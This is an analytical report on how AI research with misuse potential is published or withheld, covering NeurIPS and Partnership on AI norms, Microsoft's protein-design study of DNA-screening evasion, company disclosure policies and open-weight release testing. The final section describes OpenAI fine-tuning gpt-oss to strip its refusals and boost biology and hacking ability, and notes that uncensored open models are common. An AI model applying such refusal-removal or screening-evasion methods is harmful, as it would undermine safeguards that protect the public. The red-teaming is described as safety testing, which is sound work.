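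The NeurIPS code of ethics, released as a draft in 2022 and formally published in 2023, deals more directly with release. Under the code, authors should release a model with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, such as requiring users to agree to a code of conduct. If they have found a security flaw in a system, they should follow its owner's disclosure procedure. The conference does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. Ethics reviewers only advise, but in extreme cases the program chairs, who run the selection of papers, can reject a paper on ethical grounds alone. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) asked ethics reviewers to review up to five papers each, mainly between 6 and 20 July.

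Outsiders learn little about individual cases. Chen and Hyland (2025), who chaired the previous year's ethics review, said that the conference would not publicly label flagged papers and that authors could choose whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers.

Rejecting a paper also does not stop it from circulating. NeurIPS lets authors post their work online before and during review, so a paper may have been public for months when an ethics reviewer first reads it. By then the chairs can only refuse the conference's approval. A company can announce a model on its own website without submitting anything to a conference.

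### The Partnership's six recommendations

The Partnership on AI spent two years holding meetings on these problems. Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) addresses two recommendations each to researchers, to the people who lead them, and to conferences and journals:

1. Researchers should report what their paper contributes and why they did the work, what consequences it might have, and how much computing it used.
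2. Researchers should make it normal to discuss those consequences with colleagues, for example in seminars.
3. Research leaders should review possible consequences earlier, beginning when a team first forms its ideas.
4. Research leaders should commend people who point out harmful consequences.
5. Conferences and journals should assess how well authors have thought about consequences, as part of ordinary peer review.
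6. Conferences and journals should set up a separate process, with experts from several disciplines, for papers that may be too risky to publish as they stand.

The computing figure is there partly for security reasons, because it helps readers estimate who could afford to train a similar model. The Partnership on AI wanted the amount of discussion to match the size of the contribution, to avoid pages of generic warnings. Researchers reporting a small improvement could cite someone else's account of the dangers and add a sentence or two. The Partnership recognised that a small improvement can also push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such papers to the separate process.

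The document's best idea is to keep the last two recommendations separate. Authors will disclose fewer risks if reviewers reject papers over the risks they disclose. The Partnership therefore wanted peer reviewers to reward frank discussion of risks without judging whether the work was too dangerous. The expert panel would judge that, using more than the authors' account, and would look for a way to publish, such as removing details, releasing the work in stages or giving the code only to vetted people.

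The Partnership also listed ways its advice could go wrong. The extra work would take time from research and from overstretched reviewers. Researchers might come to resent a box-ticking exercise, or believe they had covered every risk when they had missed a serious one. They might play down their contribution to avoid having to discuss it, and companies might draw attention to harms unrelated to their main business. A thorough list of misuses could also guide malicious readers, so the Partnership suggested showing the full list to reviewers and publishing a redacted one. It also worried that the pressure to show a clear benefit would discourage basic research, and that judgments of risk are subjective and vary between cultures. The split verdicts at NeurIPS later that year supported the concern about subjectivity.

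For harder cases, the Partnership suggested exploring an advisory body like the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. It had reservations about this model, partly because the board is American and AI research is international. The board had also once recommended removing parts of some research but changed its mind after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the researchers would have complied.

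### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders

A review panel needs a way to judge papers, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) proposes one for assessing whether publication will increase or reduce misuse. It leaves out the wider benefits of open science, such as economic growth and public scrutiny of laboratories, so it covers only part of the decision to publish.

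Shevlane and Dafoe first consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from one another. If so, publication adds little. They then consider whether attackers could use what they read. Some papers contain everything an attacker needs, while others are useless without a lot of money and further skill. Attackers can also misuse defensive research, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who can apply a finding but could not have made it, a range of ability they call the "Goldilocks zone". This range depends on what the researchers release, since code helps people with less skill and weights help people who cannot afford to train a model.

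The same two factors apply to defenders, since a warning does not help people who already know of the danger or cannot act on it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people will work on a solution after publication, whether an effective solution exists, and how hard it is to get everyone to adopt it. The more harm an attack could do, the more it matters whether publication helps attackers or defenders more.

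Researchers often justify publishing by saying that someone else will soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude this argument and want researchers to ask which decision they would like the whole field to make. That makes sense for a conference, which can apply one rule to all its authors. It is less convincing for a single laboratory whose rivals will publish regardless, because holding back only delays the result until a rival publishes it.

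Attackers may well find a flaw in a widely used program on their own, because software flaws are plentiful and usually easier to discover than new science. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to most users. Telling the maker first and the public later therefore tends to favour defenders. The result changes if the remedy is expensive. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, though he had followed the custom of his own field, computer security.

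A few attackers could develop a method for imitating a person's voice themselves, but many more could use one if researchers published working code. Criminals have already telephoned a company using a faked voice of its chief executive. They exploited the habit of recognising people by their voices, which is useful, deeply ingrained and impossible to patch. A detector might help, but someone would have to run it on private calls, it would sometimes flag genuine speakers, and attackers could train their system to evade it. Releasing the code therefore looks harmful on balance. Unskilled criminals would find a general description without code harder to use, though it might still prompt others to write their own. The researchers could also put extra effort into building and publishing defensive tools.

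Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their reasoning is sound, but they do not say how to weigh the factors against one another, so two careful people could disagree about the same paper. Their conclusion also applies less clearly to some kinds of AI. For example, publishing a model that finds software flaws is partly like publishing the flaws themselves, since defenders can also use the model to find and patch flaws, provided they can do so as fast as attackers exploit them.

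### A procedure for withholding research

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, is concerned with the opposite danger, that researchers will call something an information hazard in order to hide it. The proposal covers only research on making AI systems safe and keeping their behaviour acceptable to people, but other fields could borrow the procedure. It has four levels of disclosure:

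| Level | What the researchers release |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, evaluation methods and summary results, and data where the law allows |
| L1, redacted | The same, without sensitive details such as weights or methods of attack |
| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who agree to terms |
| L3, delayed | The fact of the restriction and the reason for it now, the material later |

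Researchers who want to restrict something must convene a committee that includes at least the study's lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no connection to the study and an outside expert. When the knowledge is proprietary, a company may use its own safety team instead of the outside expert. It still needs a named external reviewer if the researchers claim that their work reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failures. Research used to justify deploying a system needs a standing committee that keeps minutes.

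The committee fills in and signs a five-part template covering who could misuse the material, how and on what scale; how plausible and severe the harm is; whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it; which level of disclosure applies; and when, or on what condition, the committee will reconsider. A missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction, so whoever wants secrecy has to justify it. A public log records the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsideration and the names of the members who signed. Anyone who objects can trigger a second review by a committee in which at least half the members are new.

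In 2019 OpenAI promised to discuss its GPT-2 strategy again in six months, but gave outsiders no formal way to contest it. Navaie's template would provide one, but it doesn't ask whether attackers could get the material elsewhere or what defenders lose without it, as Shevlane and Dafoe would. It also doesn't require the committee to include anyone the misuse would harm. People could also learn from a public log that something is worth hiding, which was part of what attracted the student who tried to replicate GPT-2.

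Nobody has yet tested the procedure in practice. Navaie tried a related system for scoring research practices on eight papers, three of which a second person also scored, and describes the whole scheme as a proposal that still needs validation. Navaie expects that a laboratory adopting it alone would take on burdens its competitors avoid, and therefore looks to conferences, funders and regulators to require it.

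Prunkl and colleagues pointed out that the NeurIPS rule takes effect only once the research is complete. The same objection applies to Navaie's committee, which has the further weakness of meeting only when somebody proposes to withhold something. The committee can prevent unjustified secrecy, but it cannot stop a reckless release, because a team that intends to publish everything never has to go before it.

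By the time a review committee meets, the researchers may have finished the work. They already know how they did it, and someone may leak or steal the files. The committee can still decide whether to release the weights, but it is too late to decide whether the research should be done. Late review is therefore a much bigger problem for ideas than for models and code.

An earlier review would catch more, but reviewers would have to guess at results that do not exist yet. Navaie leaves some room for early review, because researchers are supposed to register their plans publicly in advance, and a team that wanted to keep its plan secret would presumably need the committee's approval before starting. The committee would then see projects early when the researchers themselves already recognized a danger. A team that found a dangerous result by accident would still reach the committee late, and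 only if it chose to withhold something.

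## Protein-design findings held by a third party

Scientists usually buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and the larger ones screen each order for genes that could produce something dangerous, such as a toxin. In late 2023 a team led by Microsoft found that AI could redesign hazardous proteins so that the screening software often failed to recognise them. The team eventually tested more than 75,000 redesigned versions, and after an update the software caught all but a small fraction of those most likely to work. Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and their colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025.

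The team was looking for a weakness, so they knew from the start that they might find something they should not publish in full.

### The work before publication

Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wanted a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), Greg McKelvey, then a White House biosecurity official, brought the early paper to the workshop and told Horvitz he probably shouldn't distribute it.

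As is customary in computer security, the team then told those who could fix the flaw before telling the public. In Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz describes ten months of confidential work with DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers. Around July 2024, the team alerted the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of more than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries, and pointed its members to the updated software. The team posted a preprint in December.

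The comparison with computer security fits better here than it did for GPT-2 because a few companies could issue a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this favours telling those companies first. The companies issued the fix before the public knew of the flaw. But because of the secrecy, a DNA supplier outside the confidential group may have kept using the old software without knowing of the problem.

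Fixing the software took much less time than deciding what to publish. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said that the major screening products had a first fix within a week or two and that the team wrote its first paper within a month. The team then spent one and a half to nearly two years deciding what the published version should include and how to release it. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that took part, pointed out that the design tools in the study were two years old by then. He would like someone to repeat the exercise every six months, which would be impossible if each round took this long to publish.

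### What the paper left out

The team consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. Some said that nobody could build defences without the information, while others thought the possible consequences were so grave that nobody should ever share it.

The team left sensitive details out of its first submission to *Science* and explained why in the manuscript. The peer reviewers wanted some of those details included. The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

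The team then asked of each part of the material whether publishing it would change the risk at all. This test of marginal risk led them to publish more as well as to withhold some things. Tessa Alexanian, a co-author, says the *Science* paper contains a lot of information that the preprint had left out. The team withheld the redesigned sequences, the record of which ones the screening software had caught, and the code. Alexanian thinks these might make things easier for someone who already meant harm, but she does not claim that publishing them would lead to widespread misuse.

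### How IBBIS holds the material

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit based in Geneva, now holds the data and code. It keeps them in tiers by how much harm they could cause, so a researcher who needs only the less sensitive data need not be given the code.

Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Alexanian, who is also IBBIS's technical lead, says the team based the rules on the checks DNA companies make on their customers. The team expects most applicants to qualify, and concentrated on what should rule someone out. An applicant needs a reason for wanting the data and either a recognisable institution or a good explanation for not having one. IBBIS tells rejected applicants why it turned them down and invites them to reply if they disagree.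 Accepted applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

This is fairer than what happened in 2019, when OpenAI chose four partners for GPT-2 and other researchers had little idea how to become one. But rejected applicants have to dispute the decision with the organisation that made it, whereas Navaie's procedure would send a disputed restriction to a committee with new members.

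Microsoft funded the scheme by giving IBBIS an endowment meant to cover storage and the handling of requests permanently. Horvitz took the idea from the One Hundred Year Study on AI at Stanford, whose endowment is meant to last as long as the university does. If IBBIS can no longer do the job, another trusted organisation is to take over, and if the hazard fades, the holder can declassify the material. In his account, Horvitz does not name a successor or say what evidence would show that the hazard had faded. The second omission seems more serious to me, because a committee of biosecurity experts has little to gain from declaring something safe.

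IBBIS is less independent than the phrase "third party" suggests, since its technical lead co-wrote the paper and Microsoft funds the scheme. IBBIS can release more later but cannot retrieve a file from someone who breaks the agreement.

### The influenza papers of 2011 and 2012

Biologists had tried to arrange something similar more than a decade earlier. H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each made a version that could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

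US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). It unanimously recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. According to *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012), the researchers and both journals agreed, but *Science* wanted a written government plan for giving the omitted details to responsible scientists who asked for them.

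No such plan appeared. In February 2012 a World Health Organization meeting recommended full publication, over the objections of the NSABB's chairman, Paul Keim, and of Anthony Fauci, who headed the US institute for infectious diseases. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reported the split. In March the NSABB reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position, voting unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

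The majority gave its reasons in NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012). It thought the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and withholding them could damage international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data could be misused directly and doubted that the health benefits would come soon.

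There was also a practical reason to publish in full. Ken Berns, a board member, told Holtcamp that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international way to pass on the details and no agency was willing to take on the job. CTV News reported that US export-control law would have prevented anyone from sharing the redacted data, and that one board member said the board would have preferred to keep the redactions. At least some members seem to have voted for full publication because the alternative was to keep the details from the people who needed them, though the new evidence alone may have been enough to change some votes.

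### Why one case had a holder

The Microsoft team had much more time to arrange a system for sharing its finding than the government had for the influenza papers. The journals already had those papers when the NSABB saw them, and the government had about four months, during a public dispute, to devise a system. The Microsoft team kept its finding quiet, so it could wait until it had one. IBBIS did not exist when the team found the flaw. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* recounts that IBBIS began work in 2024, following a 2020 call for a common international way of screening DNA orders.

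Money and law also mattered. In 2012 a government would have had to run the scheme under its own export rules, but in 2025 a company paid a willing charity to run it. Horvitz does not discuss export law in his account, so it is unclear whether private control avoided that obstacle.

The biggest difference was probably who needed the withheld details. Health officials and laboratories in many countries, including some where the virus was circulating, had a claim to the influenza data, and a slow committee might have wasted valuable time. The DNA companies had their fix before the protein paper came out. The remaining applicants were mostly researchers who wanted to check or extend the study, and they could wait. IBBIS's scheme therefore solved an easier problem than the one the US government had failed to solve, and it might well have worked poorly for H5N1.

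The NSABB recommended publication but also called a mechanism for controlled access to sensitive findings a "critical need".

### Replication, fairness and scale

A scientist whom IBBIS approves can check the study properly, which is an improvement on an earlier project. Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) describes that project, in which an AI tool proposed 40,000 molecules with the properties of nerve agents. The researchers published a warning but withheld the structures. However, anyone without approval must trust part of the *Science* paper without being able to check it, and a critic who has promised non-disclosure might be unable to show the evidence for a mistake.

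People with access to the files also cannot determine from them how dangerous the redesigned proteins are, because the team never made any of them. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that laboratory work would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might forbid it. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues have since run tests with harmless proteins and concluded that design tools are not yet reliable enough for the misuse people feared. If that conclusion holds, the case for restricting the data is weaker than it looked in 2023, though better tools could strengthen it again.

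The rule about recognisable institutions is likely to be hardest on researchers in poorer countries. A committee will quickly recognise Stanford but may never have heard of a small university elsewhere, and an independent researcher has to rely on a good explanation. *Know your scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes that research institutions take responsibility for vetting their own staff and vouch for them before they use biological AI tools. This could widen the gap, because vetting is easier for a university that can afford people to do it. IBBIS could let outsiders judge its fairness by publishing how many applicants it accepts from each country.

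It is also uncertain how many papers such a scheme could handle. Alexanian says her search alerts turn up dozens of papers on AI and biology every week, and a committee could not negotiate over each one for a year and a half. But very few papers should need such long negotiations. Holtcamp cites a review of 3,444 progress reports to the US National Institutes of Health, which flagged 2.9% as possibly dual-use. Another review flagged 1.6% of 734 research registrations and, on closer examination, found none that anyone could readily use to harm the public. Both reviews predate today's AI tools, so the share may be higher now.

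Journals may have more trouble noticing the few sensitive papers. Of 155 life-science journals that answered a survey Holtcamp describes, only 7.7% had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. In the case of *Science*, the researchers raised the problem themselves and brought a solution and the money for it. A small laboratory with an equally sensitive result would need someone else to fund the solution.

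### Later use

Alexanian said in 2025 that IBBIS was already talking to other groups about holding their data. In January 2026 Carter proposed controlled access to the design tools themselves in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. This proposal is closer to what Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview than to holding one paper's data.

The model has been used at least once more. In July 2026, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues published a follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, in a different journal. They withheld the supplementary data as a potential information hazard and directed requests to IBBIS. They needed only a two-sentence note to do this because the arrangements that had taken so long to negotiate were already in place. Most of the team had worked on the first study, so it is not yet clear whether researchers with no connection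 to IBBIS will also hand over their data.

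## Company rules on publishing research: Google DeepMind and OpenAI

The Microsoft team wanted to publish its protein study and spent most of its time working out how. Other scientists at AI companies may not reach that stage, because their employer can stop a paper before they submit it to a journal or conference.

### Google DeepMind's review

Google DeepMind owes much of its reputation to published research. Two of its scientists won a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, a protein model that over 2 million researchers have used, as Sherwood News notes in *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design that OpenAI used for GPT-2 and its successors.

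On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. It cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind already reviewed papers, but the scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Papers on generative AI that the company considered "strategic" now had to wait six months. Researchers also often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

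DeepMind blocked some papers entirely, ITdaily reported in *Gemini Above All*. One employee told the Financial Times that the company had stopped a paper showing that Gemini, Google's language model, was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The same employee said DeepMind had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because it feared publication would look like a hostile tit-for-tat.

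DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its updated policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to the company told the newspaper that it still published hundreds of papers a year. This person denied that DeepMind blocks papers on security flaws, and said it publishes them after giving the maker a chance to fix the flaws. The person also said the changes were meant to help researchers who were frustrated at spending time on work the company would not approve for strategic or competitive reasons.

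Nearly all of this comes from anonymous interviews, and the two sides contradict each other about the ChatGPT paper. But they agree on the main point, that DeepMind turns papers down for competitive reasons, which the person defending the policy took for granted.

### Two motives and one procedure

Suppose a researcher writes a paper showing how to train a strong model with half the computing power. The company has a commercial reason to keep the method private, because a competitor could use it to catch up. It also has a safety reason, because a careless developer could use it to reach a dangerous capability sooner. If the same managers weigh both reasons, even the researcher may never learn which one determined the decision, and people outside the company usually don't know that the paper exists.

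The two motives conflict over some papers. If a company's model is less safe than a rival's, publishing this hurts sales but helps everyone deciding which model to trust. The decision about the Gemini paper therefore looks commercial, if the employee described it correctly. The decision about the ChatGPT paper is harder to classify. A safety reviewer would want to wait until OpenAI had fixed the flaws, but the employee described a worry about appearances, which is neither a safety reason nor an attempt to gain an advantage over OpenAI.

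The length of a delay is weaker evidence of its purpose. A delay for safety should ideally end when something has changed, as when the DNA companies updated their screening software. A fixed six-month delay for anything "strategic" looks more like an attempt to protect a lead, although a company might choose a fixed period because it is easy to administer. Outsiders have this evidence only because DeepMind staff talked to a newspaper.

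Navaie's public log of withheld material would help somewhat, since a company would have to categorize each refusal to publish. But the company could still label a commercial refusal as a safety one, and someone independent would have to read the papers to check.

### Private by default

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a much stricter rule in 2018. Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most new results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because publication would help safety in a specific way. MIRI worried that a better understanding of how advanced AI might work would also help people build it. Soares also thought researchers would think more freely if they did not have to consider what the public might do with each idea.

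MIRI was funded by donations and had no product to protect, so a commercial motive for its secrecy is implausible. The secrecy still made its work hard to judge. At the end of 2020, MIRI reported that the research programme behind the policy had largely failed, which was as hard for outsiders to check as a claim of success would have been.

Anthropic stated a narrower rule in its *Core Views on AI Safety* of March 2023. It said it generally does not publish research aimed at making models more capable, such as more efficient training methods, because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It does publish much of its safety research. Unlike MIRI, Anthropic sells access to its models, and a company with no interest in safety would also keep its best training methods from competitors, so the rule alone is poor evidence of Anthropic's motive.

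In 2026 Anthropic gave METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) access to some of its private internal data. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley that studies how capable AI models are and what risks they pose. Developers give it access to their models but do not pay it for this work. METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, analysing Anthropic's data and interviewing employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that much of the speed-up came from using AI to do AI research. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

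Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk giving others a road map for going faster. Both the commercial and the safety reason could easily be true. Anthropic's 2023 rule makes the safety reason believable, and the company was about to hold a very large public share offering.

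METR had read the missing pages, so the public is in a better position than it is with DeepMind's blocked papers. But METR said that people had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal. Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, among other things, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had concluded that nothing obvious would slow the company down within a year, which is the conclusion readers would most have wanted to check. METR also compared Anthropic's public risk report from August with the internal data and found that the report understated how much development was speeding up, which nobody could have discovered from the published documents.

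### What OpenAI disclosed

Later in November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the log-perplexity of the company's base models (models that have had only pre-training) since GPT-3.5. AI companies normally guard this measurement of their progress as a trade secret, according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

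To measure log-perplexity, researchers give a model text it has not trained on. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Log-perplexity is the average of −log *p* over the whole text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this the pretraining loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to that average, assuming natural logarithms. A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI uses a fixed sample of its own code as the test text.

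Pachocki linked the scores to abilities that appeared at each level:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | New abilities that he cannot predict |

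He gave no model sizes, amounts of computing, training data or methods. In a footnote, he attributed the rapid improvement in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing and less to automation, though he said AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

Pachocki acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but he thought the urgent need for the industry to agree on safety measures outweighed this. He wants developers to use perplexity and other metrics to set common limits on development. He says the decision to publish took some consideration, but doesn't say who took part or whether OpenAI consulted anyone outside the company. Xataka's *OpenAI le ha puesto un número a la inteligencia de sus modelos* suggests that OpenAI also wanted to stay in the news and make its figures the reference for everyone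 else. Decisions to publish can therefore have mixed motives too, but outsiders can examine the published figures whatever the motive was.

### What METR calculated

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) plotted the log-perplexity scores of 13 models against their release dates and fitted two straight lines. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and less than five months at the later one.

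The figure of seven is not very reliable because the earlier slope is close to zero, so a small change in it greatly changes the ratio. METR has since given a range of four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

People also disagree about the cause. The LessWrong forum user gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the break coincides with a model, code-named Spud, that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research producing results at once. Before then, OpenAI had struggled to scale up its pre-training. If gw is right, much of the steep fall was OpenAI catching up after a bad period, and the fall may not last. Pachocki's footnote about long-term research fits this explanation reasonably well.

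Part of the bend could come from the measurement. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how its models divide text into tokens. If a model divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average can rise even though the model is no worse. This could have hidden some progress in the flat years and made the later fall look more sudden. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of this general kind. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out, and notes that OpenAI itself admits the test text is small.

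Pretraining loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Much of the gap comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success. This happens after pretraining, so pretraining loss doesn't reflect it.

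In 2026 the discrepancy is reversed. OpenAI's loss shows a break, but Techkoll reports that two capability indexes, including METR's own, show no matching one. METR tentatively attributes this to models also differing in how well they use long outputs, a skill that improves benchmark scores but that loss does not measure. OpenAI's disclosure therefore gave outsiders a warning sign they could not have got from those indexes, but they can't tell from it how serious the warning is.

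### Oversight and help to competitors

Pachocki's figures also gave OpenAI's competitors useful information. Mowshowitz reads the curve as showing that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A competitor that had stalled at the same point and concluded that pre-training was exhausted now knows that large gains remained. It also knows roughly what score OpenAI's models had reached when they began to produce important mathematics. Bostrom used the fission bomb to illustrate this kind of help. The figures help competitors much less than the transformer paper did, because they don't explain how to lower the loss.

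Microsoft could use them more directly because it already had OpenAI's test text. With OpenAI's permission, it reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Companies without the text cannot make this comparison. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested using new test sets and scoring models per byte of text instead of per token, so that companies could compare models that split text into tokens differently.

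On 4 December Anthropic published its own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) said he was responding in kind and that laboratories rarely share such data. METR thinks Anthropic's loss has also fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. The two companies used different texts, so their loss levels are not directly comparable.

On the same day, McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ floating-point operations, a count of arithmetic steps. Companies usually keep this figure secret for competitive reasons. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, he accepted that publishing it put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage but thought its public importance outweighed this. The figure is useful to regulators because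 a law that covers only models above 10²⁶ operations would miss some very capable ones. Anthropic had called that threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June it has recommended one ten times lower.

In these cases, publishing seems to help the public more than it helps competitors. A government can learn a good deal about how fast AI is advancing from loss curves and computing totals, whereas a competitor mostly learns how far behind or ahead it is. Publication rules should therefore treat measurements of progress differently from methods for achieving it. DeepMind's reported label, "strategic", could cover both. McCandlish's road map argument is convincing when applied to the techniques behind Anthropic's speed-up, but much less so when applied to its size.

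Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and argued that OpenAI's disclosure shows such numbers cannot be very commercially sensitive. That inference is hasty, because OpenAI said it was giving something away, and a company with worse figures might lose more by publishing them, for instance if they alarmed investors. But a company that refuses to publish any loss figures now has to explain why its case differs from OpenAI's, Microsoft's and Anthropic's.

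Before Anthropic published, Mowshowitz suggested that securities law might explain its silence. The company had just gone public, and he thought it might have to wait until 14 December, when a period of restricted communication ended. Anthropic published on 4 December.

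## Open weights: gpt-oss and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep the model, change it and pass it on. This gives a competitor far more than seeing a developer's loss curve, which shows roughly how good its models are. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, after removing hacking material from the model's training data.

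### Testing what a model could become

A developer cannot recall open weights or monitor how people use them, so it has to check the model before release, including what other people could turn it into. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) points out that attackers can train away a model's refusals or train it directly for harm.

Developers had mostly tested only the version they were about to publish. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers of recent open models had estimated harm by how often the model refused unsafe requests. But people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so a high refusal rate is little evidence of what a determined user could do.

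A licence offers little more protection. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes that their licence prohibited. They also note that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they fine-tune it, and that standard tests often miss the change.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

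In July 2025 OpenAI indefinitely postponed its open model (TechTarget, *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model needed more safety tests. OpenAI released it in two sizes on 5 August. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end processor, so hardware costs would not keep many people from using it.

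OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. Its researchers then simulated an adversary with technical skill, good infrastructure and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while largely preserving its abilities. They also trained it further in biology and hacking, using the methods OpenAI uses for its reasoning models. OpenAI did not release the altered versions and published only an outline of the procedure.

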